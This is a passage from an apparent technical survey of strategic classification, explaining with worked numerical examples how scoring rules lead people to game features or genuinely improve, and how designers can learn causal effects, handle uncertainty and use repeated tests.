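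At p = 1, no monotone rule works. A type A student who studies gets 4 on the test and 1 on homework, and one who spends half the time copying gets 2 and 5. To prevent copying, the rule must rank (4, 1) at least as high as (2, 5). Both scores in (2, 5) are higher than those of an honest type B student, who gets (1, 4), so honest type A students must rank above honest type B students. Swapping the types gives the opposite ranking, which is a contradiction.

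Alon and colleagues turn this argument into a general condition. One agent can *imitate* another if some undesirable use of effort lets the first match or exceed every feature that the second achieves honestly. A rule must then reward the first agent's honest result at least as well as the second's, or the first would imitate the second. These relations form a graph, with an arrow from each agent to everyone that agent can imitate. A monotone rule can get everyone to behave well if and only if there are honest effort profiles for which no closed loop of arrows includes an agent who strictly exceeds the one they imitate. The two students meet this condition when p is at least 4. When the condition holds, a suitable rule ranks agents by whom they could imitate and rewards them in that order.

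Alon and colleagues also construct classes with any number of types in which a nonlinear rule gets everyone to behave well and no weighted sum works for more than one type. A teacher may still prefer weighted sums, because the best one is easier to find. With a fixed number of grade components, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the weights that get the most students to study. Finding the monotone rule that does so is NP-hard.

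Rules of this kind are no use in the job test, which has only one score to reward.

### When every change is real

In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, people differ in where they start but not in what their effort achieves, and improvement is possible because the model excludes gaming. People may still work on the wrong features, because the designer sees only some of the features that matter.

Let the vector w_f be the weights of all features in true quality, scaled to length 1. Cost is proportional to the straight-line distance moved, so people move in the direction of the published weights w. If w is also scaled to length 1, each unit of movement raises quality by w · w_f, the sum of the products of corresponding weights. The best linear score uses the true weights of the visible features, which are the *projection* of w_f onto them, because this brings w as close to the direction of w_f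 as visible features allow. If quality depends equally on three features and the designer sees two, this rule raises quality by 0.82 per unit of movement, compared with 0.58 for a rule that rewards only one of them.

With a pass mark, the gain in average quality is the product of two quantities:

- w · w_f, how well the direction of the rule matches true quality;
- the average distance people move to reach the mark, counting those who are already above it or too far below it as zero.

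A designer who keeps the projected weights and adjusts only the mark can guarantee just 1/(4rc) of the best possible gain, because those weights may leave few people just short of the mark. Here r is the largest distance of anyone's features from the origin, and c is the cost per unit of movement. With r = 10 and c = 1, the guarantee is a fortieth of the best possible gain. The algorithm that guarantees about a quarter tries a grid of values for w · w_f and, for each value, looks for the mark with the most people within reach below it.

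Using this algorithm on the job test would be a mistake. It favours boundaries with many people just below them, and in the job test those are the people who memorise. The designer would see scores rise as predicted, but skill would stay the same.

Shrivastava and colleagues, who treat new features as if people had always had them, make a weaker version of the same assumption. In their model, the chance that someone is qualified depends on a weighted sum of their features and never falls as the sum rises. Write η(x) for the chance at the original features x and η(x′) for the chance after the response. Someone who was unqualified then becomes qualified with probability

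(η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)).

Suppose applicants with a score of 9 have a 40% chance of being qualified and those with a score of 10 have a 55% chance. The formula then gives an unqualified applicant who moves from 9 to 10 a 0.15/0.6, or 25%, chance of becoming qualified. It gives the same 25% to an applicant who gained the extra point by memorising answers. The employer cannot detect this error from past data, because the data come from people who were not yet responding to the rule.

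Under this assumption, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that a rule designed as if all responses were gaming makes no more errors than one that ignores responses. To see why with one feature, suppose the chance of being qualified reaches one half at a score of 10, and people will move up to 5 points. If the pass mark is 10, everyone between 5 and 10 moves up to 10, where each has only an even chance of being qualified. If the pass mark is 15, those people stay where they are and are rejected, correctly more often than not, while people between 10 and 15 move up to 15 and become more likely to be qualified.

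Shrivastava and colleagues recommend the stricter rule when the designer can't estimate η reliably. It is safer for accuracy, but it gives people below 10, who are the most likely to be unqualified, no reason to improve.

### When effort is a gamble

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model still allows gaming but makes the results uncertain. Each person chooses once between improving, gaming and doing nothing. Improvement costs more than gaming but tends to raise the score further, meaning that it is at least as likely as gaming to add any given number of points or more.

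Suppose a programming course costs 1.5 in total and adds between 2 and 4 points, with every amount in the range equally likely. Memorising costs 0.4 in total and adds between 0 and 2. Passing is still worth 2.

| Points short of the pass mark | Expected net gain from the course | Expected net gain from memorising | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Memorise |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Take the course |
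| 2.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | Take the course |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Do nothing |

Applicants memorise if they are less than 1.1 points short, take the course if they are between 1.1 and 2.5 points short, and otherwise do nothing. Some people improve even though memorising is cheaper per expected point (0.4) than the course (0.5).

Applicants have a reason to improve mainly because memorising can add only so many points and nobody can do it twice. Even without chance, if the course always added 3 points and memorising always added 1, applicants between 1 and 3 points short would still take the course. But if applicants could memorise a second batch of questions for another 0.4, with an independent result, someone 1.5 points short would have a 72% chance of passing and an expected net gain of 0.64, which is more than the 0.5 from the course.

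In general, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find three patterns:

- When improvement is fairly cheap, people near the mark game and people further away improve, as in the table.
- At a moderate cost, people further away still try gaming as a long shot.
- When improvement is expensive enough, everyone who responds games.

The costs and likely results of gaming and improving determine the pattern of people's behavior. The pass mark determines only which people fall in each part of that pattern, so when improving is the more expensive action, no pass mark makes people improve.

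In the cheap case, raising the mark can make some applicants improve instead of gaming. An applicant with a skill of 9.5 memorises when the mark is 10, but takes the course when it is 11 and they are 1.5 points short. But an applicant with a skill of 8 takes the course when the mark is 10 and gives up when it is 11. Whether a stricter mark produces more improvement depends on how many people are in each position.

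Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a firm that anticipates people's responses sets a higher pass mark than one that does not. In the cheap case, more people then both improve and pass. Fewer unqualified people pass by gaming, but more of the qualified do, because the higher mark would otherwise exclude them. The proof requires symmetric score distributions and several conditions on how far apart the qualified and unqualified groups are. It also assumes that anyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified, however little their score rises.

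These shifts matter when a firm sets separate marks for two groups to make its decisions fairer. It might aim for equal acceptance rates, either overall or among the qualified. Usually this means a lower mark for the disadvantaged group and a higher one for the advantaged group. Under further conditions on where the marks lie, the disadvantaged group then improves less and its unqualified members game the classifier more, while the advantaged group improves more. In the example, lowering a group's mark from 10 to 9 leads a member with a skill of 8.5 to memorise instead of taking the course. This can happen even when the groups have the same costs and opportunities and differ only in their current qualifications.

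### When the test can partly detect gaming

If learning and memorising produce different patterns of scores, the designer can favour the pattern that learning tends to produce. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) studies this possibility. In its model, each person can comply, cheat or do neither, and the designer sees a noisy signal that tends to be highest when the person complies and lowest when they do neither. The cost of complying varies from person to person, and the designer doesn't know anyone's cost. Cheating costs each person a fraction m of their cost of complying, and m is the same for everyone.

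Let S₁, S_χ and S₀ be the chances of passing after complying, cheating and doing neither. Cheating delivers a fraction (S_χ − S₀)/(S₁ − S₀) of the advantage of complying, at a fraction m of the cost. Nobody with a positive cost of compliance cheats if m is at least as large as the first fraction. If m is smaller, someone who gains r from passing complies only if their cost is at most

r(S₁ − S_χ) / (1 − m).

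If cheating fools the test completely, S₁ equals S_χ and this limit is zero. Then the only people who comply are those who would do so without any reward, and the impossibility result holds again. Any further improvement depends entirely on the test's ability to tell compliance from cheating.

The designer can change these chances by moving the pass mark. Suppose signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 after learning, 1 after memorising and 0 after neither. Passing is worth 2, and m is 0.4/1.5 = 0.27, as in the job test.

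| Pass mark | Who learns (by total cost of learning) | Who memorises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.93 | 0.93 to 2.56 |
| 1.5 | Up to 1.04 | 1.04 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Up to 0.93 | 0.93 to 1.02 |
| 3 | Up to 0.31 | Nobody |

Raising the pass mark from 1 to 2 removes nearly all the memorising but hardly changes who learns. A pass mark of 3 removes the rest but also discourages most of the learners, because even someone who has learned the material passes only 16% of the time. An applicant for whom learning costs 1.5 does not learn at any of these marks. To get that applicant to learn, the employer would need a test that separates the groups better.

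A designer may not want more compliance, however. Penn and Patty show that an employer who cares only about correct decisions may do best to reward *low* signals, which discourages compliance. Decisions are hardest to get right when half the population complies, so pushing compliance towards zero can help. In one of their examples without cheating, such a rule is 87% accurate with 7% of people complying, while the best ordinary pass mark is 85% accurate with 91% complying. They prove that this cannot happen if the designer meets two conditions. The first is preferring that a person has complied, whichever decision that person receives. The second is not preferring wrong decisions for both compliers and non-compliers. A designer who maximises accuracy fails the first condition, because rejecting someone is correct only if that person did not comply.

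Once cheating is possible, the best rule may have two cut-offs, at least for normal and similar distributions. It may reject people whose signals fall between them and accept everyone else. Cheaters' signals are often in that middle range, so rejecting it makes cheating less attractive. Accepting some low signals also makes it more attractive to do nothing.

Such rules work in the model because nobody in it can choose to send a lower signal. On a real test, an applicant who knew that the employer accepted low scores could leave answers blank.

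## Learning which efforts improve the true outcome

The designers in these models know which actions raise the attribute and which raise only the features. Many real designers don't know this, and they can't learn it from a correlation in past data, as the example of open-source contributions showed.

Even with complete data on contributions and skill, the employer may be unable to tell whether contributing improves skill. Suppose both are measured as differences from their averages. In one possible world, contributions have a variance of 1, and skill equals contributions plus independent noise with a variance of 1. In another, skill has a variance of 2, and contributions equal half of skill plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. If everything follows a normal distribution, both worlds produce the same distribution of data, with variances of 1 for contributions and 2 for skill and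 a covariance of 1, so a larger sample would not help the employer tell them apart. Yet getting everyone to contribute one unit more raises skill by 1 in the first world and has no effect on skill in the second.

A related problem arises when one feature closely tracks another. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, give the example of a university whose records show that an applicant's high-school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day both predict success. Suppose that good grades help cause success and the car is only a sign of other advantages. If the two features always have the same value in past data, a rule that counts only grades fits as well as one that counts only cars or one that averages the two. Once applicants start renting fancy cars, the three rules no longer predict success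 equally well.

### Why designing incentives requires causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt's distinction between gaming and improvement becomes a formula when applied to a whole population. Let Y be the true outcome and f the published rule. The improvement that f encourages is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

The first term is the average outcome that people with given original features would have had if they had made the changes that f makes worthwhile. Miller and colleagues classify a rule as encouraging improvement if I(f) is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. A rule that nobody responds to therefore counts as encouraging gaming, as does one that helps some people and harms others equally.

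The sign of I(f) depends on how much effort it takes to change features, as well as on which features are causes. The earlier rule that rewards only an effect of the outcome raises the average outcome if changing the cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing them separately. If it takes more effort, the rule lowers the average outcome, even though the causal relationships are the same.

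Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can design improvement incentives can also solve a hard problem in causal inference. They assume a tool that takes the joint distribution of features and outcomes and the cost of each change, then returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports failure if none exists. A researcher who knows which pairs of variables have a direct causal link, but not which way each link runs, can use this tool to find the direction of every link, one at a time. The procedure for contributions and skill is as follows.

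1. Treat skill as the outcome.
2. Give the tool a cost function under which changing contributions is free and changing anything else costs more than any decision could be worth.
3. If the tool returns a rule, contributions affect skill. If it reports failure, skill affects contributions.

The model excludes circular causation, so if skill affects contributions, changing contributions cannot affect skill. No rule can raise skill in that case, so the tool has to report failure.

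When contributions affect skill, Miller and colleagues construct a rule that raises average skill. They assume that some change in contributions would do this, although the right change may depend on a person's original features. The rule accepts only people who make exactly that change. The change overwrites the original number of contributions, so the construction includes a copy of that number that is too hard for anyone to alter.

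The assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. But it can fail if, for example, a course helps half of those who take it and harms the other half by the same amount, and nobody can tell in advance who will benefit. The course then affects skill, but no rule about who takes it raises average skill.

Past data generally do not establish the direction of causation, so no tool that relies on them alone can always succeed. Miller and colleagues caution that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", since designers can still use ordinary methods of causal inference, including experiments. The theorems show that designing for improvement requires some causal reasoning.

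Modeling costs raises the same difficulty. Several papers assume that larger improvements cost more and that changes that bring no improvement are free. Miller and colleagues show that anyone who can build such a cost function from data can also find the direction of causation, because a change is free only when it fails to raise the outcome.

### Refitting a rule as people respond

A designer who can publish new rules can learn from more than past data. Each rule leads people to change something, and the designer can see from their later outcomes whether the change helped. Bechavod and colleagues study a simple form of this process, in which the designer just keeps the rule up to date. Let w be the published weights and w\* the true ones. The outcome is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in w\*, plus noise. A feature with a true weight of zero has no effect on the outcome.

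1. The designer publishes w.
2. Each person who arrives has a budget B and pays cₖ for each unit of change in feature k. They spend the whole budget on the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost, |wₖ|/cₖ, and change it by B/cₖ.
3. The designer observes the changed features and, later, the outcome.
4. After a batch of n people, the designer refits the weights to all the data so far by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors, and publishes the result.

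Suppose that each university applicant has a budget of 0.6, and that a point of grades costs 1.5 and a point of car costs 0.4. The university starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. Spending one unit on a car raises the score by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 points, while spending it on grades raises the score by only 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Every applicant therefore rents a car 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 points better than the family's own, and the rule now predicts 0.75 points more success than these students achieve.

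When the university refits the rule, the different weights that fitted the old data equally well no longer do. Without noise, only a weight of 1 on grades and 0 on cars fits the new data. The next applicants spend their budget on grades, raise them by 0.4 points and do better at university as a result. Improving a car by one point still takes less of the budget than improving grades by one point, but the new rule ignores cars, so a better car cannot replace better grades.

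### How much the designer learns

Bechavod and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the weights. Let d be the number of features and τ the number of people so far. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(Σ (wₖ − w\*ₖ)²) ≤ K√(dτ log(4d/δ)) / (λn),

where the sum covers only features that somebody has changed. K and λ are constants that depend on the noise, people's costs and budgets, and the spread of the original features. The result requires each batch to contain at least on the order of d²√τ/λ people, apart from a logarithmic factor.

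If the number of batches stays fixed, n grows in proportion to τ and the bound shrinks like 1/√τ, so quadrupling the number of people halves it. Dividing the same people into more batches weakens the bound. With 10,000 people, it is five times as large for ten batches as for two. If people change a feature in only one batch, the size of that batch limits what the designer can learn about that feature.

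The constant λ gets smaller as changes in different features become more correlated. If everyone who rented a better car also raised their grades in the same proportion, the university could not tell which change had helped. λ also gets smaller if few people change a feature, or if they change it only slightly.

If nobody changes a feature, its effect on the true outcome may remain unknown no matter how many people arrive. Suppose applicants' cars and watches both track their initial grades perfectly, and applicants then change only their grades. The university learns that grades have a weight of 1, but weights of 5 on cars and −5 on watches fit the data as well as zero on both, because the two cancel out.

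The designer must therefore choose among rules that fit equally well. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which keeps the weights as small as possible, and it can stop the learning. Bechavod and colleagues give an example with two features whose true weights are 1 and 2. Everyone starts at zero on both and can change them by a total of 1. If the initial rule favours the first feature, everyone raises it by 1 and has an outcome of 1. Any rule with a weight of 1 on the first feature fits these data, and the minimum-norm rule gives the second feature no weight. Everyone therefore keeps changing the first feature, and the designer never learns that the second is worth twice as much.

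Their remedy is to start from the minimum-norm solution and add a large weight in directions that the data have not yet covered. In the example, the designer might publish weights of 1 and 3. Everyone then raises the second feature and has an outcome of 2, which reveals that feature's true weight. With large enough batches and a large enough added weight, people change every feature within d batches. For T people, the best batch size is about T/d, and the error is then at most on the order of d√(d log d / T).

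Bechavod and colleagues prefer refitting the rule to past data over rewarding one feature at a time, because a bank would not want to ignore most of what it knows about a customer just to learn which features matter. Their tie-breaking rule is somewhat less artificial, since each published rule fits all past data as well as any other. But it can still put a heavy weight on something like cars, and a whole batch of applicants then puts effort into cars before the university learns that they don't improve the true outcome.

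### Deceit reveals nothing about causes

The process works only if people really change the features rather than fake them. Bechavod and colleagues contrast a student who studies for an exam with one who cheats. Studying raises both the exam score and mastery of the subject, so the designer can see that the two are connected. Cheating would leave mastery unchanged whether or not they were connected, so the designer would learn nothing about causes from it.

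Deceit can mislead the designer. Suppose the employer from the job test compares applicants before and after announcing that the test decides who gets hired. Everyone memorises, so scores rise by a point but performance on the job stays the same. The employer might conclude that whatever raises the test score is useless, as the university correctly concluded about cars. Yet learning the material would have raised applicants' scores and made them better programmers.

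If a quarter of the points gained came from learning, the same comparison would suggest that each extra point on the test adds a quarter of a point of skill. That figure depends on the mixture of learning and memorising that the rule produced, so it would be wrong for a new rule that produced a different mixture.

### Separating causes from people's backgrounds

Bechavod and colleagues also assume that nothing outside the visible features affects both those features and the outcome. A student's family background can easily raise both test scores and later results at university. The least-squares estimate of the test's effect then includes some of the effect of background.

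Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, show that variation in the published rule can correct for this. They treat the rule as an *instrument*, a quantity that meets three conditions:

- It changes the features.
- It affects the outcome only through those features.
- It has no connection with people's backgrounds.

A university can meet the last condition by varying its weights at random. Suppose it raises the weight on grades for randomly chosen applicants. Their grades rise by 0.4 on average, and their later results rise by 0.2. If only grades changed, each extra point of grades raises later results by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Applicants' backgrounds don't distort this ratio because random assignment makes them the same on average under either rule. With several features, Harris and colleagues use one regression to estimate how the rule changes the features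 and another to estimate how it changes outcomes, then combine the two. In a simulation where they set the true effect of an admissions test to zero, least squares still estimated a positive effect, while their method's estimate converged to zero.

They bound the error by a multiple of 1/(σ²√T), where T is the number of applicants and σ is the standard deviation of the random changes in each weight. Halving σ therefore requires about 16 times as many applicants for the same guarantee. Applicants may consider randomly different rules unfair, which gives a university a reason to keep σ small.

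The method fails if the rule also leads people to change a factor that affects the outcome but is hidden from the designer. Learning for the job test does this, since it raises a skill the employer never observes directly. Harris and colleagues limit their method to settings where hidden factors, such as family background, are hard to change. They also assume linear relationships, quadratic costs and people who know the rule, and they advise checking these assumptions before trusting the estimates.

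### Better outcomes, better predictions or true weights

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) focuses on hidden factors that people can change. It distinguishes three goals a designer may have: improving outcomes for the people scored, predicting those outcomes accurately, and estimating the true weights correctly. These goals may require different rules when the designer can't see every cause.

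Their example is a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, by one unit each. Buying a car makes a customer drive two units more defensively to protect the purchase. Learning to ride a motorcycle earns the licence but makes the customer two units less defensive. Minivan drivers are often careful parents, but switching to a minivan doesn't make anyone safer.

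| What the insurer rewards | Change in safety after people respond | Usefulness for prediction | Direct effect of the feature on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | +2 per unit of effort | Low, since existing owners are no safer | 0 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | High, since careful people drive them | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | 1 − 2 = −1 per unit of effort | Low, since new riders are less safe | +1 |

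An insurer that wanted to know the true weights would give the licence a positive weight, and its customers would have more accidents as a result.

To find the rule with the best outcomes, Shavit and colleagues first give every feature a weight of zero and measure the average outcome. They then reward each visible feature in turn, with a new group of people each time, and measure how much the average outcome changes from that baseline. The final weights are proportional to these changes. In the insurance example, the changes are 2, 0 and −1, so the best rule rewards car ownership and penalises the motorcycle licence half as heavily. If the weight vector has length 1, this rule raises safety by 2.24, compared with 2 for rewarding car ownership alone.

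With d visible features, the method takes d + 1 rounds, or one round if the designer tries the rules on separate groups at the same time. The designer doesn't need to know what each action does or how many causes are hidden. The method relies on quadratic costs, which make each person's response proportional to the published weights, so the effects of separate rewards add up.

This method avoids the obstacle that Miller and colleagues describe. Their hypothetical tool receives only a distribution of past data and a cost function, whereas a designer who publishes a rule and watches the results is running an experiment. However, predictions are worse while the designer tries out rules. Each round also has to wait for outcomes to appear, so the method suits short-term creditworthiness better than success over a career. It needs new people in every round, because those who remember earlier rules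 may respond differently.

Accurate prediction is harder. Shavit and colleagues split the prediction error into the error for people as they originally were and the error in predicting how much their responses change the outcome. Finding the best balance between the two is difficult in general, but they give an efficient method for cases where the best rule for people who don't respond overestimates the benefit of responding. In those cases the designer can reduce the weights that are too high, but if the rule underestimates the benefit, the designer has to raise weights by unknown amounts.

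The method for estimating the true weights assumes that the designer sees every feature that matters. The designer first learns how people respond to each reward, then publishes a rule chosen to spread the features out, which makes the least-squares estimate more precise.

Shavit and colleagues write that the true weights serve all three goals when no cause is hidden. Their formula for the weights that most improve outcomes supports this only in special cases, because those weights also depend on how easily people can change each feature. For example, suppose two features matter equally and a unit of effort raises the second twice as much as the first. The formula then gives the second feature four times the weight of the first. With weights again scaled to length 1, outcomes rise by 2.9 under the formula's weights and by 2.5 under the true weights.

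### Accurate decisions when every change is real

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how people's ability to improve affects the number of examples a designer needs. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a rule learned from a random sample should, with high probability, make few errors. The designer sees the features of past people and whether each was qualified, and knows which class of rules, such as pass marks, the true standard belongs to.

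Each person can reach a set of points by improving. Anyone the rule rejects moves to an accepted point within reach, if there is one, and the true standard then determines how qualified they are at that point. The designer makes an error if the decision is wrong after the move. If a person can reach several accepted points, Attias and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the person moves to one where the decision is wrong, if there is one. Requiring a qualified person to put in effort to be accepted does not count as an error.

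For example, an employer might use a test with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, on which anyone can genuinely raise their score by up to 0.05. The employer sets the pass mark at the lowest score of any qualified person in the sample. This mark is never below the true standard, so everyone who passes is qualified. If it is at most 0.05 too high, every qualified person below it can improve enough to pass, and the employer makes no errors. About 90 examples give a 99% chance of this. When people can't improve, no finite sample can make zero error this likely.

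The same caution works for any *intersection-closed* class of rules, meaning that for any two rules in the class, the rule that accepts only the people they both accept is also in the class. Rules that set a minimum and maximum for each feature have this property. The designer picks the narrowest rule in the class that accepts every qualified person in the sample. This rule accepts no point where someone would be unqualified, so people who move to get accepted always become qualified.

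Outside these classes, learning can fail. Attias and colleagues prove this for finite sets of possible features when three conditions hold:

- Every rule in the class rejects some particular point.
- The class is not intersection-closed on the remaining points.
- The designer must choose a rule from the class.

Some population and some pattern of possible improvements then defeat every such designer.

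Ordinary learning theory is also unreliable here. In that theory, a designer can learn a class from examples exactly when its VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is finite. When people can improve in response to the classifier, a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. For example, if everyone can reach every point, the designer can find one qualified person and accept only people with the same features. Everyone then adopts those features and becomes qualified, however flexible the class is.

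As a contrasting example, suppose everyone scoring between 0.25 and 0.75 is qualified except at one unknown score, and only people outside that range can move. A sample will almost certainly miss the exception. A rule that accepts much of the range may include it, and in the worst case we assume everyone outside the range moves to that score. A rule that accepts little of the range rejects many qualified people who can't move. The expected error is at least a quarter, even though the class has finite VC dimension. This example depends heavily on people choosing the one bad score, which they would have no reason to prefer.

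Real change can make qualified people worse, so it isn't always easier to handle than deceit. An athlete who trains for strength, for example, may lose the endurance that the selector wanted. But when every available change leads to a qualified state, the designer's error under any given rule is no higher than if the changes were cosmetic, and it can be much lower. Suppose everyone can reach every point and half of the people start out qualified. If changes are real, the designer needs only one qualified example to reach zero error, whereas if they are cosmetic, the error is at least one half.

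Much of this depends on excluding gaming. In the job test, suppose the job requires a skill of 10 and the employer learns a cautious pass mark of 10.3. If applicants could only learn, everyone who reached the mark would be qualified. But they can also memorise at 0.4 per point, so everyone with a skill above 5.3 passes, including many who can't do the job. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) therefore treats people who can both improve and game as a separate case.

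### When people do not know the rule

The people being scored may not know how much weight each feature carries, or how much changing one feature will affect another. Efthymiou and colleagues model such a person's beliefs about the weights or the causal effects as normal distributions, which represent a best guess and a degree of uncertainty. The person looks for the least demanding effort that gives at least a chosen probability of passing.

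Someone who knows exactly how much each feature adds to their score, and for whom each unit takes a constant amount of effort, puts all their effort into one feature. Someone who is uncertain may do better to split it. Suppose an applicant can build real projects or add keywords to a CV, and a unit of either takes the same effort. Projects add 1.2 points per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 because the employer has not explained how they count. Keywords add 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the applicant knew that every unit would add exactly the average, they would only build projects. To have a 90% chance of passing with the least effort, they should put about 93% of their effort into keywords and 7% into projects, assuming the two uncertainties are independent.

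Sometimes no amount of effort can give an applicant a 90% chance of passing. If the applicant can use only one feature, which adds 1 point per unit on average with a standard deviation of 1, more effort increases the uncertainty as fast as the expected gain.

For costs that grow like the length of the effort vector, Efthymiou and colleagues derive a simple formula when the uncertainties about different features' total effects are independent. Effort on feature f is proportional to

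μ_f / (k₁ + k₂σ_f²),

where μ_f is the expected effect of a unit of effort on the score, σ_f² is its variance, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. People therefore favour features that they expect to matter and understand well. Explaining how the desirable features count draws effort towards them, while vagueness about the undesirable ones has a similar effect.

Efthymiou and colleagues illustrate the risk with a doctor who scores patients on conditions such as high blood pressure and obesity but can't reliably observe their habits. Patients who know how much each condition counts towards the score still put much of their effort into diet and exercise, since these improve several conditions at once. As patients become less certain of these weights, they shift towards treating the conditions directly. A change in diet affects all four conditions in the model, so its effect on the score depends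 on four uncertain weights. With the estimates the paper uses, the variance of that effect is nearly three times that of treating one condition.

However, *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) finds cases where revealing only part of the rule gives the most accurate decisions, though in its model every change people make is gaming.

### When no feature rewards improvement

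Learning can find a rule that makes improvement worthwhile only if such a rule exists. Suppose the employer with the job test uses Shavit and colleagues' method and rewards the test score for one group of applicants. With constant costs, they all memorise and perform no better than a group with no test, so any measured gain is noise. The method scales its final weights to a fixed length however small the gains are, so the employer should check that the gains are real before using them. Otherwise, chance alone may determine the rule.

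The result would be different if the employer also saw a portfolio that applicants could improve only by doing real projects. If the employer rewarded the portfolio for one group, it would see that group's performance rise and would have found a rule that works. But κ for real projects was already 1 before the experiment began. If κ is below 1 for every improvement action, applicants will game every set of weights the employer tries, and further testing will not change how much effort learning and memorising take.

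## Sequences of tests and skills that last

Averaging four tests made learning worthwhile because a point of skill counted on all of them. An employer can get a similar effect by giving tests one after another. If people keep most of their skill between tests but have to memorise new answers for each one, learning helps them on several tests while memorising helps on only one. This works even if learning and memorising each take as much effort as before.

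### Effort that carries over

In *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021), Harris, Heidari and Wu add repeated rounds to Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. The designer announces the weights for all T rounds at the start. The agent has one unit of effort to spend in each round and wants the highest total score across all rounds. Some kinds of effort carry over, so a unit spent on action j in one round also counts as Ωⱼ units in every later round.

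In the classroom example, suppose that a unit of studying raises both marks by 1, a unit of cheating raises the test mark by 3, and a unit of copying raises the homework mark by 3. In a single round, no weights induce study, because 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1. Now suppose that there are three rounds, that each mark has a weight of 0.5 in every round, and that knowledge carries over fully but the effects of cheating and copying don't. A unit of study adds 1 point to the grade in the current round and in each later round, so it is worth 3 points in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. A unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5 points once. The student therefore studies in the first two rounds and cheats in the third. No weights can induce study in the last round, because it is the same as the single-round case.

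Harris and colleagues also work out how many rounds the designer needs. Suppose all the weight is on one feature, which a unit of improvement raises by p and a unit of gaming by q. Improvement is at least as good as gaming if the number of rounds still to come is at least

(q − p) / (Ω₊p − Ω₋q),

where Ω₊ and Ω₋ are the shares that carry over, and the bottom line must be positive. If only the test counts in the classroom, this gives (3 − 1)/1 = 2 further rounds. The designer should choose the feature that needs the fewest rounds to beat every trick. The published theorem takes the minimum and maximum in the opposite order, which would give zero further rounds here and contradict the one-round result.

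In the job test, a unit of effort adds 0.67 points if spent on learning and 2.5 if spent on memorising. If skill lasts and memorised answers don't, learning becomes the better choice once it counts on four tests, because it then adds 2.67 points in total. Even if only a tenth of the learning carried over, a long enough series of tests would make it worthwhile, because in this model any skill that survives to the next round is never lost. Harris and colleagues also assume that agents value a point in the last round as much as one in the first, plan perfectly, and know how everything works.

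Weighted sums remain as powerful as other monotone rules when there are several rounds. Harris and colleagues also state that, without diminishing returns, a designer who can induce two effort plans can also induce their average, and their algorithm for finding the best weights depends on this. The earlier physics and history example contradicts this claim even with one round, since the school could induce study of either subject but not an equal mixture. The algorithm is therefore unreliable when one trick, such as coaching, raises several features.

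### Levels, promotion and forgetting

In their multi-level paper from February 2026, Huang and colleagues replace the total score with a series of rising pass marks, and allow for people forgetting a little between tests. Suppose the employer tests its programmers every year and has several pay grades, or levels. Level l has a pass mark μ_l, which is zero for the lowest level. Each year goes as follows.

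1. A programmer with skill x learns a⁺ points and memorises a⁻ points, then takes the test.
2. A score that reaches the mark for the next level brings promotion by one level. A score below the mark for the current level means a drop of one level. Anyone in between stays put.
3. The programmer receives a reward of r for each level above the lowest.
4. Skill at the start of the next year is γ(x + a⁺) + δ(l′ − 1), where l′ is the new level.

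The *retention factor* γ is the share of skill that survives to the next test. The *boost* δ represents the better opportunities to learn that come with a higher level. In Huang and colleagues' example, a teacher calls on a student more often in class after the student does well in an exam. Memorised points don't appear in step 4, so they don't help on the next test.

The programmer maximises total reward minus total cost over an unlimited number of tests. Rewards and costs that arrive t tests from now are multiplied by βᵗ, where the *discount factor* β is close to 1 for patient people. The designer chooses the number of levels and their marks, and wants people to reach the top level without gaming.

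### The effective price of improvement

Anyone who learns a point could get the same scores on every test by memorising instead. They would need to memorise 1 point now, γ points for the next test to replace what would have remained of the learning, γ² points for the one after, and so on. In today's terms, this costs

c⁻(1 + βγ + β²γ² + …) = c⁻ / (1 − βγ).

If that is less than c⁺, memorising is the better choice. The scores are the same, so the levels, rewards and boosts are the same too, whatever marks the designer has set. This gives Huang and colleagues' first result, Proposition 2.1: if

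(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻,

nobody ever improves under any sequence of marks.

The left-hand side is the *effective price* of improvement. Learning a point of skill costs c⁺ today, but γ of that point remains at the next test. Reaching the same skill level at that test therefore takes γ fewer points of learning, which saves γc⁺. That saving is worth βγc⁺ today, so having the extra point for one test costs c⁺ − βγc⁺. Similarly, the cost of owning a tool for a year is its purchase price minus what it is still worth at the end.

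In a one-shot setting, the effective price is the full 1.5. With repeated tests it depends on the product of patience and retention.

| Discount factor (β) | Retention factor (γ) | Effective price of learning a point | Cost of memorising a point | Can any sequence induce learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.4 | Not ruled out |
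| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.4 | Yes |

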